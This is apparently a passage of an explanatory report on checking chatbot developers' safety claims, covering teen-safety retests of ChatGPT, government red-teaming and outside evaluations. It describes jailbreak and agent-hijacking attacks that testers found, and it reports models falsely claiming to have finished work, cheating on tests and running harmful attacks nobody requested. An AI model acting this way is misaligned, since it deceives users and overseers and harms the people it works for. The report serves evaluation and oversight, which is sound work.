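The app roughly halved GPT-4o's harmful behaviour on a different measure, used by Kirgis and colleagues. If it had also halved the older models' rates of reinforcing delusions, those rates would have been about 35 to 41 per cent instead of 69 to 82. The newest models would still have done better in most cases, though the one at 36 per cent would have been no better than some of the old ones. So it is fairly clear that the newest models reinforce delusions less often, but the size of the improvement for people who used the app is uncertain.

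No outsider can correct this, because the old app no longer exists. A developer might be able to rebuild it from saved settings, but outsiders can compare two versions in the app only while both are available. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 that period lasted months, but for many updates it lasts a few days or does not exist. Researchers who want a baseline for the next version have to record the current one before the developer replaces it.

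### When another model does the scoring

Large comparisons such as Transluce's, which covered 50,000 conversations, depend on AI judges because human graders could not read that many in a reasonable time. OpenAI also uses AI judges in its own safety tests. The judges' error rate varies between studies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 measures. The majority of experts agreed with its AI judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.667. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases.

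Random errors by an AI judge, like those by OpenAI's clinicians, would make an improvement look smaller than it was. On delusions, Transluce's judge gave at least one model a rate of 2 per cent, which would have been impossible if it had wrongly flagged a sixth of harmless conversations. It therefore cannot have raised many false alarms, though it could still have missed harmful conversations.

The greater risk is that the judge's errors favour the newer versions. Newer models often begin by expressing concern and recommending professional help. If a judge gives this too much weight, it will miss harmful material in newer models' answers more often than in older ones, and the new versions will look safer than they are. This can happen even when the judge agrees with experts overall, so agreement would need to be measured separately for old and new models.

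Transluce published its transcripts, scoring rules and more than a million of the judge's decisions, so others can check the result. Someone who doubts it could take a few hundred conversations from GPT-4o and from a recent model, remove the model names, and ask clinicians to grade them.

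## Outside retests of live products after an announced fix

CCDH and Transluce ran their comparisons mainly through the API, which leaves out parts of the product such as parental controls. To find out whether those parts have improved, someone has to test the app itself before and after the developer changes it. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, did this in 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

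In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised stronger protections, additional alerts for parents and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat its prompts after the launch. It finished testing on 28 September. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, was published on 7 October and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. OpenAI objected to the method, since it could hardly argue that a version tested nine days before publication was out of date.

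### How the institute ran the test

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters, settings and interface features within ChatGPT, rather than a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts it identifies as belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute's testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Because OpenAI introduced the new mode gradually, the testers checked after the launch that it was active on their accounts.

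One part of the test used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these prompts called for a referral to some kind of help. Testers then recorded whether each response named a crisis hotline, referred the user to a specific professional, pointed to a general medical resource or suggested talking to a trusted adult. The institute did not measure how often its scorers agreed. But seeing whether a response names a hotline takes little judgment, far less than deciding whether it is "desirable", as OpenAI asked its clinicians to do in 2025.

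### What changed after the launch

| Share of responses to the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

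According to the institute's summary, ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made. This refers to the 26 per cent of responses that offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. Before the launch the figure was 23 per cent, a difference of about six responses. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

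Other changes slightly exceeded their margins of error. Hotline referrals fell by 10 points (give or take about 9), and suggestions to involve a trusted adult rose by 7 points (give or take about 6). These margins are rough because the responses were not really independent. ChatGPT now seems to send teenagers to adults they know more often, and to hotlines and professionals less often, which is worse for those who can't safely confide in anyone at home.

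The average also conceals large changes in opposite directions:

| Subject of the prompt | Responses naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Hotline referrals for substance use rose from 4 to 58 per cent, while those for depression almost disappeared, so a developer and a critic could each cite accurate figures to support opposite conclusions. More referrals are also not always better. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one.

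The institute requires a chatbot to offer help in at least 95 per cent of cases that warrant it, for each of five severe harms. ChatGPT for Teens failed on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. Crisis referrals had also missed the threshold before the launch, although the summary's phrase "fell below" could suggest a decline. For suicide and self-harm, 88 per cent of responses offered some resource both before and after the launch, and for disordered eating the share rose from 78 to 83 per cent.

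KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, lists the refusal of sexual role-play among the safeguards that worked. ChatGPT refused all such requests both before and after the launch, so the test shows no improvement. When asked for violent role-play, ChatGPT sometimes stated a limit and then wrote the scene anyway, as it had in the first round. A scorer who looked only for a refusal would have counted those answers as safe.

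The clinicians judged much of the advice after the launch to be sound. Some of it, especially on eating disorders, was better than before. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm, so the institute's main complaint about crisis conversations is that it too often failed to direct teenagers to help. OpenAI's October 2025 tests used a broader definition of a bad response, so the two sets of failure rates are not comparable.

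### Whether the new mode caused the changes

The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, midway through the second round. The captions to the institute's examples give the test date and the account's age, plan and settings, but not the model, so readers can't tell whether the testers encountered GPT-6 Astra.

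Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped to separate the two effects, because adult accounts don't use the teen mode. If hotline referrals had also fallen by 10 points on those accounts, a change in the model would be the likelier cause. If referrals had stayed the same, the teen settings would be the likelier cause. The institute did test accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and for a different purpose.

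The institute's earlier ratings are less useful for measuring change. Since Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high risk" in October 2025, the institute has added tests of severe harms and longer crisis conversations. It warns against using the two assessments, which appear to show a decline, as a direct measure of how the product changed.

### The dispute over parental alerts

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when OpenAI identifies a serious concern about the child's safety. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They posed as four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit disclosures, but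 no alerts arrived.

OpenAI told the institute that it cannot send alerts until about three hours after accounts are linked. It cited security and scale as the reasons, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. A spokesperson said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active. The institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

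The help article OpenAI published before the launch, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, mentions no waiting time, so the testers could not have learned about the delay from it. The current version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says it may take "up to a few hours" before alerts can go out. OpenAI added this after reviewing a draft of the institute's report.

The institute also said it had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. Yet its report says that alerts about eating disorders started only on 10 September, 16 days into the second round, so any earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have triggered them. The report doesn't date the individual alert tests, but one example from a free, linked account is from 17 September, so at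 least some of the testing on such accounts took place after the new alerts began.

The strength of the result depends on how many accounts were able to produce an alert, a number the institute has not published. If 13 accounts could, the absence of alerts would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that such a conversation triggers an alert no more than about 21 per cent of the time. With five accounts, the limit would be 45 per cent. Even two accounts without an alert would be good evidence against a reliable system, because if alerts worked 90 per cent of the time, both accounts would fail to produce one only 1 per cent of the time (0.1²).

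According to KJZZ, Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, said that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still gave no alerts. If the activation period had ended before the conversations on those accounts began, his conclusion that the alerts are unreliable is well supported. But the institute says only how long the accounts were linked. On an account that stayed linked for four hours, the whole conversation may have taken place in the first hour. The institute could settle this by publishing when each account was linked and when its first message was sent.

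OpenAI's second explanation was that a technical problem may also have delayed the alerts, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. This is a weaker defence, because the same problem could have delayed alerts to real parents.

Outsiders can't tell where the process failed. Before a parent receives an alert about self-harm or disordered eating, OpenAI's system has to flag the conversation and a trained reviewer has to judge the concern serious. The system may have flagged nothing, or a reviewer may have read the conversation and decided against an alert. OpenAI could probably find out from its records if it knew which accounts the institute had used. A month after the report, however, OpenAI still said only that the testing "may have" ended too early (Marketplace, *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026).

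OpenAI added that, in that case, the tests would not establish whether the alerts work as designed. That is correct, but the tests would still have revealed a weakness in the design. A parent who links accounts because a child is already in crisis may get no alert during the first few hours. OpenAI's instructions did not mention this until the institute's test.

### Why other accounts produced alerts

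The institute did receive four alerts during its wider testing, two in each round:

| | New accounts | Account tested before launch | Account tested after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Use during testing | One conversation of up to an hour | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts |
| Alerts | None | Two | Two |
| Timing | – | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

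The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time might be no better protected than someone with a new account. But the accounts also differed in plan and probably in how long they had been linked, and either difference could explain the result.

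The alert dates give some reason to doubt the institute's explanation. The first alert after the launch came on 28 August, three days after the second round began, so that account could not have had weeks of history unless the testers had used it earlier. The alert about disordered eating came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced such alerts. The start of the feature may therefore explain the timing better than the account's history.

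An older case also suggests that an alert did not always require weeks of linked use. In October 2025, in the week that OpenAI introduced parental controls, a father wrote in an article carried by the Greek site LiFO that an alert about a risky conversation had reached him after 24 hours. His account could have been linked to the teenager's for only a few days. This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

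The four alerts show that results can differ between accounts on the same product, though the cause is unclear. This affects any claim that a developer has fixed a failure. If a tester reports no alert on a new account, and the developer then gets one by repeating the conversation on a paid account that has been linked for months, the problem may look fixed even though the product hasn't changed. A tester who used an old account first and a new one later could mistakenly report a regression.

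Testers could isolate the effect of an account's history by linking 20 accounts on the same plan, waiting a day, and then holding the same conversation on each. Half the accounts would already have weeks of sensitive conversations and half would have none. A large difference in alerts between the two groups would support the institute's explanation. Testers could study the effect of the plan in the same way.

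Registered age has an even larger effect, because it can determine whether the teen protections apply at all. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning middle school and saying outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched the accounts to teen mode. OpenAI says it estimates age partly from how people use their accounts, so a longer test might have turned out differently. A retest that used only accounts registered to teenagers would have missed this gap.

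According to OpenAI's help article, some changes to settings apply only to new chats, while existing ones keep their previous settings. Someone who returns to an old conversation to check a fix may therefore still be testing the old settings.

### Funding and other interests

Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, among the institute's funders. It acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report for factual errors but had no say in the findings.

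The funding could create pressure in either direction, since the institute receives money linked to the company it tested and from one of that company's main competitors. Its political work is another interest, because Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a new California law on chatbots and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The institute's report found that ChatGPT failed tests based on three of the law's requirements, which supports the case for the law. OpenAI also endorsed the law. The failures were not violations, because the law does not take effect until July 2027.

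These interests are unlikely to have affected the count of responses that named a hotline. They could have had more influence on the 95 per cent threshold and on the decision to give the worst safety rating to any product that misses it for a severe harm. Someone who distrusts the institute can set aside the rating and still use the before-and-after figures. It also helps that at the launch, before it knew how the new mode would perform, the institute said in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that it would publish a full assessment.

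### Checks with a handful of prompts

Journalists can test a product within days of an announcement, but usually with far fewer prompts. After OpenAI published its October 2025 figures, the Guardian sent the updated GPT-5 several prompts that suggested suicidal thoughts, and some answers still contained potentially dangerous information.

OpenAI reported a large improvement, not the end of the failure, so a single bad answer does not refute its claim. In its own automated test, the updated model still failed in 9 per cent of difficult conversations about self-harm. If the Guardian's prompts were about as difficult, five of them would produce at least one failure 38 per cent of the time (1 − 0.91⁵), and ten would do so 61 per cent of the time. The Guardian's result is therefore compatible with the improvement.

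A few prompts cannot show how common the failure is. By the same calculation as for the alerts, five good answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Bad answers are also more newsworthy than good ones, so readers need to know how many prompts a journalist tried before finding the ones in the article.

Live Science's 2025 check had the advantage of reusing queries from the RAND-led study, but ChatGPT appeared to use different models for logged-in and logged-out users. A reporter who tested without logging in might therefore have blamed the new model for another model's answer. OpenAI could have correctly replied that its new model had not given that answer, even though logged-out users might still have received it.

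## Tests run with the developer's cooperation

When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, it could not tell readers which model had answered or why alerts had failed to reach parents. A developer that cooperates with outside testers can supply that information. It can also give them access before release, so they can report faults and test the developer's fixes before the public uses the product. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes this cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). At best, this leaves no lag, because testers have already checked the version that is released.

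### Faults repaired within days

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such collaborations, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both are government bodies that test advanced AI models, and they test OpenAI's under voluntary agreements.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release in July 2025. It found two security weaknesses, which it at first thought were harmless because of other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

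The public learned of this on 12 September, about two months after the test. Cooperation therefore sped up the repair much more than it sped up publication. The repair matters more to users, and early publication could have helped attackers.

OpenAI does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the repair. The check would have needed only a few attempts. If the repair had changed nothing, an attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). Five failures would therefore have been good evidence that the reported attack had stopped working, though not that every variation of it had.

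From May 2025, AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and tested OpenAI's repairs to them. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans and selected protections so that AISI could examine one layer at a time. The teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked them again. The testing continued through both products' releases in July and August.

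According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many prohibited requests. Its attempts also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

This is better evidence of improvement than a replay, because the testers changed their approach as the safeguards changed. But the account is OpenAI's and gives no success rates for the first and last rounds. OpenAI also used some of AISI's jailbreaks both to improve its monitors and to measure them, so a better score on those jailbreaks would be weak evidence that the monitors catch new ones. AISI's finding that new attacks became harder to devise is more informative.

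### Repairs that AISI could not confirm

In April 2026, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. It needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak, which succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, and OpenAI says in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI "was unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the same, based on AISI's account.

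OpenAI also writes in the card that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its campaigns with other outside testers, but this does not cover AISI's jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the repair, though it accepted that the repair might well have worked. OpenAI released the model without waiting for AISI to repeat the attack on a correctly configured version, which would probably have taken little time, since AISI had needed only six hours to develop the attack.

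Three months later, AISI and OpenAI carried out several rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6, the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

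A developer can repair every known fault and still have a product that experts can break in an afternoon. AISI's results support the claim that the developer fixed what the testers found, but not the broader claim that the product now resists this kind of attack. The results may also overstate the danger from ordinary attackers, because AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and it saw immediately when a classifier had flagged something. A criminal would have none of this information and might need much longer.

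The hours that AISI spent on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 do not show which model was harder to break unless AISI had the same access to both. In cooperative tests generally, if the developer opens up more of the system for each new model, testers may find more faults even though the product has improved.

### Tests on earlier checkpoints

Testers who start before release often have to work on an unfinished model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI writes that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version and report any differences as needed. OpenAI does not explain how the checkpoints differed. SecureBio also tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that generation.

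For GPT-5.5, CAISI and AISI received what OpenAI calls a "representative launch checkpoint". Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users or developers, also had a checkpoint described as representative. The checkpoints may have been almost identical to the released model, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's description.

A slight difference between the tested and released versions matters more for some results than for others. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoints had expert-level knowledge of biology and declined to give detailed practical help with high-risk requests. A model is unlikely to lose much knowledge in the last weeks before release, but its refusals are easier to change, and developers often adjust them late. The knowledge finding therefore probably holds for the released GPT-5.5, while the rerun matters more for the refusal finding.

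Developers usually object that outsiders tested an old version. The same objection applies to favourable results from before release, because those tests used an earlier version than the one first released to the public.

Figures from different system cards may not be comparable, even for the same model. Apollo measured how often a model remarks that it may be undergoing a test. The GPT-5.5 card gives a rate of 22.1 per cent for that model, counting only moderate or stronger signs. The GPT-5.6 card gives 43 per cent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint and 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the 16 per cent with the earlier card's figure suggests a fall of 28 per cent, whereas the later card's own figures show a fall of 63 per cent. The checkpoint, the tasks or the scoring must have differed between the cards, so only the comparison within the later card could be like for like.

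### Newer models that did worse

According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, AISI reported in September 2026 that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a harmful attack that nobody had requested. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result is evidence about the model, not the product.

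OpenAI (2026) had written in August that some outside tests use lowered safeguards to measure capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments". This distinction limits what we can infer from the AISI result about risk to users, but it does not explain why the newer model did worse.

In a narrower test, Apollo gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. On Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in programming tasks, although the rates remained low.

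These tests concern models acting as agents, so they are not evidence about conversations on self-harm or violence. But GPT-6 Astra is the model OpenAI cited in its reply to GAO. It may well refuse the three prompts that ChatGPT answered badly in the spring and still behave worse than its predecessor in other settings. A claim that a model is safer therefore needs to specify which behaviour improved.

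### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Cooperation also does not remove the lag when a developer releases a new model between the test and the publication of the results. This happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it ran in June and early July. Both companies published their results on 27 August. By then GPT-5 had been public for more than two weeks, and neither company's tests covered it.

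The Anthropic team had an AI model play users in simulated situations, mostly in conversations of 32 turns. Another model scored the results, and in nearly all cases it was not told which model had produced them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks, when their hidden instructions encouraged them to be permissive. o3 was much more resistant. All the models, including Anthropic's own, were sometimes sycophantic, though o3 less so.

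OpenAI (2025) replied in its own post that GPT-5 showed "substantial improvements" in sycophancy and resistance to misuse, among other areas. Anthropic gave a similar answer about its new model, Claude Opus 4.1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both companies replied this way even though they had planned the exercise together and shown each other the results before publication, and OpenAI later gave GAO the same reply.

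Repeating the tests on GPT-5 would have checked OpenAI's reply. Much of Anthropic's method was automated, so even a small rerun in August could have shown whether the new model resisted the same kinds of request. The following spring, GAO obtained attack-planning information from a model in the GPT-5 series. That result does not rule out an improvement, but it shows why a developer's claim that its next model is better cannot replace a test.

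The exchange was also a limited test of the products, because both teams used the API and both companies relaxed some filters outside the models. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings will not apply to ChatGPT, and they did not aim to compare the companies' models precisely.

OpenAI warned that one of its own tests was not a strict like-for-like comparison. People had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them exactly on other models, which it said "may have other vulnerabilities not under test". The same caution applies to OpenAI's 2026 replay of GAO's prompts on GPT-6 Astra.

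### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a matching pledge on 12 September. These evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, question staff and follow a model through its release, instead of receiving one version shortly before launch. In principle, they could also run the same test on the old and new versions, which evaluators without this access often cannot do.

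Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. In October, Anthropic was still working out what access evaluators would have and how they would report. It pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work for a company with which they have other significant business, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding.

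OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the main terms. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
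| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

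thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of an employee's. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a dispute with the company, but they also know from the inside what an employee can see.

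The agreements also don't cover the disputes about ChatGPT and its users. They concern misaligned behaviour, monitoring and OpenAI's tests for these, and none includes a comparison of how old and new versions respond to people in distress or to someone planning an attack. Transluce has already made such a comparison for mental health from outside OpenAI, so it could presumably make one with inside access if OpenAI agreed. Apollo's reports will also take time. If its four months began when it signed, they will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI may have released more models by then.

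### Dependence on the developer

With more access, testers rely more on what the developer tells them. Before GPT-5 came out, METR assessed whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers probably improved the assessment, but if any had been wrong, METR might have had no way to find out.

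Developers also decide whom to invite, and evaluators may worry that they will lose access to the next model if the developer dislikes their report. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers could discourage its staff from speaking freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of the three believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

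Evaluators may also depend on the developer for permission to publish. Some existing contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports.

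The companies have good reason to be cautious, because an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a competitor or reveal a weakness before it is repaired. But the information a company wants to protect may be what readers need to judge the risk. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial solution. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so that readers at least know something is missing.

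GAO needed no permission to test ChatGPT or to publish an unfavourable result, but it could not identify the exact model, and the public had to wait months for its findings. AISI knew much more about the system and could attack each repair within weeks. A retest by a body like AISI is the best available evidence that a particular fault is gone, provided that the testers receive the final configuration. Claims that a product is safer overall are better supported when the developer did not choose all the testers.

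Readers can check a developer's summary of a test more easily when the evaluator also publishes its own report, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card links to that report beside OpenAI's summary. METR caught the model cheating on its tests unusually often, so it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities reliable. OpenAI suggests in its summary that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and greater persistence. Readers can compare that explanation with METR's full account, but OpenAI offers only its own paraphrase of AISI's favourable view of the 2025 repairs.

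## What a checkable claim of improvement must contain

A developer that calls its chatbot safer is comparing two versions. To check the claim, someone has to identify both versions, test them the same way and publish enough detail for others to judge the result. This takes seven steps, and most of the preparation has to happen before the developer replaces the old version.

### The procedure

Testers start by recording the dated version and everything else that could change an answer: the app or API, the plan, the account's registered age and history, the reasoning mode, web search, and the time of each prompt. These details can matter more than the version. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR on agentic tasks, where changing how testers set up a model affected its results much more than changing the version.

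The developer then keeps the old version available to testers after moving the public to the new one. It also has to preserve the system prompt and filters, because people used the whole product. It can limit access to approved testers, so that nobody else has to use the weaker version. The outside tests of ChatGPT on suicide, violence and attack planning took about three to 20 months to appear. A developer that deletes a version after three months would make most such results impossible to check.

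Next, the testers send both versions the same prompts, several times each, over the same days. They fix the scoring rules in advance, remove the version names and mix the answers before anyone scores them. If scorers graded the old answers in March and the new ones in June, and became more lenient in between, the new version would seem better. Scorers may still recognise the newer version's style, so testers can ask them to guess which version wrote each answer. If the scorers are right only about half the time, the blinding worked.

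Both versions should also answer held-out prompts, which the developer has not seen. If the harmful-response rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent on prompts the developer knows, but only from 40 to 30 per cent on new prompts about the same subjects, the smaller fall is the better estimate of the improvement users will see.

Fixed prompts can't be adjusted after a refusal, so skilled testers should also try to break each version afresh, changing their approach as they go. The two versions need equal time and separate teams of similar skill, since testers who have already broken one version will use what they learned on the other. Suppose nine of ten testers break the old version within six hours, and four of another ten break the new one. Even that difference falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, so these attempts are better for finding faults than for measuring rates.

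The published result should include counts. A reader can calculate from "Harmful responses fell from 142 of 356 to 107 of 356" that the rate fell by 9.8 percentage points, give or take about 7, but can't calculate either figure from "Harmful responses fell by a quarter," which describes the same result. Readers also need the test dates, the date each version reached users, the results for each subject, and the number of answers the testers excluded and why.

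Finally, the testers repeat the test after later updates, including changes to the system prompt, filters or routing. A short version of the test may be enough for a small change. But frequent testing produces false alarms. If ten updates change nothing and testers check each one at the 5 per cent significance level, they have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one apparent change (1 − 0.95¹⁰). They should confirm a surprising result with new prompts before announcing an improvement or a regression.

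### Retired models and products without version numbers

Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can send it new prompts. Testers who saved its answers can still make part of the comparison by giving the same prompts to the new version and having scorers grade both sets of answers together. To include held-out prompts, they can run a reserve set on the current version, keep the prompts and answers private, and reuse the set on the next version. Saved answers cannot replace new testing by people who adapt their prompts to the model's replies, because that requires access to the model.

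Models with open weights, which anyone can download, are an exception because outsiders can keep a copy of the old model, although they still lose any app the developer built around it.

If a product has no version number, testers cannot state exactly what they tested and may not notice an update halfway through. Testers can record the time of every prompt so that the developer can look up which version answered, if it keeps such records and is willing to share them. They can also repeat a few harmless prompts every day. A sudden change in the answers suggests an update, but stable answers do not rule one out.

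| Step | If the developer has retired the old version | If the product has no version number |
|---|---|---|
| Record the version and settings | Works for the new version; the old one depends on earlier records | Fails: testers know only the date and settings |
| Keep the old version available | Fails | Outsiders cannot confirm that the developer kept the right version |
| Same prompts with blind scoring | Works only with saved answers | Compares two dates, and an update during testing may mix versions |
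| Held-out prompts | Works only with a reserve set run in advance | Works, with the same doubt about versions |
| Fresh attempt by adaptive testers | Fails for the old version | Works, with the same doubt about versions |
| Publish counts and dates | Works | Works, but readers cannot match the result to a version |
| Repeat after updates | Works from the new version onwards | Outsiders may not know when an update has happened |

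### How many responses a test needs

Suppose testers want to detect a fall in the harmful-response rate from 40 to 30 per cent. They usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and aim for 80 per cent power, which means that four out of five such tests would detect a fall of this size. The number of independent responses they need from each version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 356

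Here 0.35 is the average of the two rates and 0.10 is the difference between them. The 5 per cent level gives the 1.96, and the 80 per cent power gives the 0.84. The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes:

| Old rate | New rate | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 40% | 35% | 1,471 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
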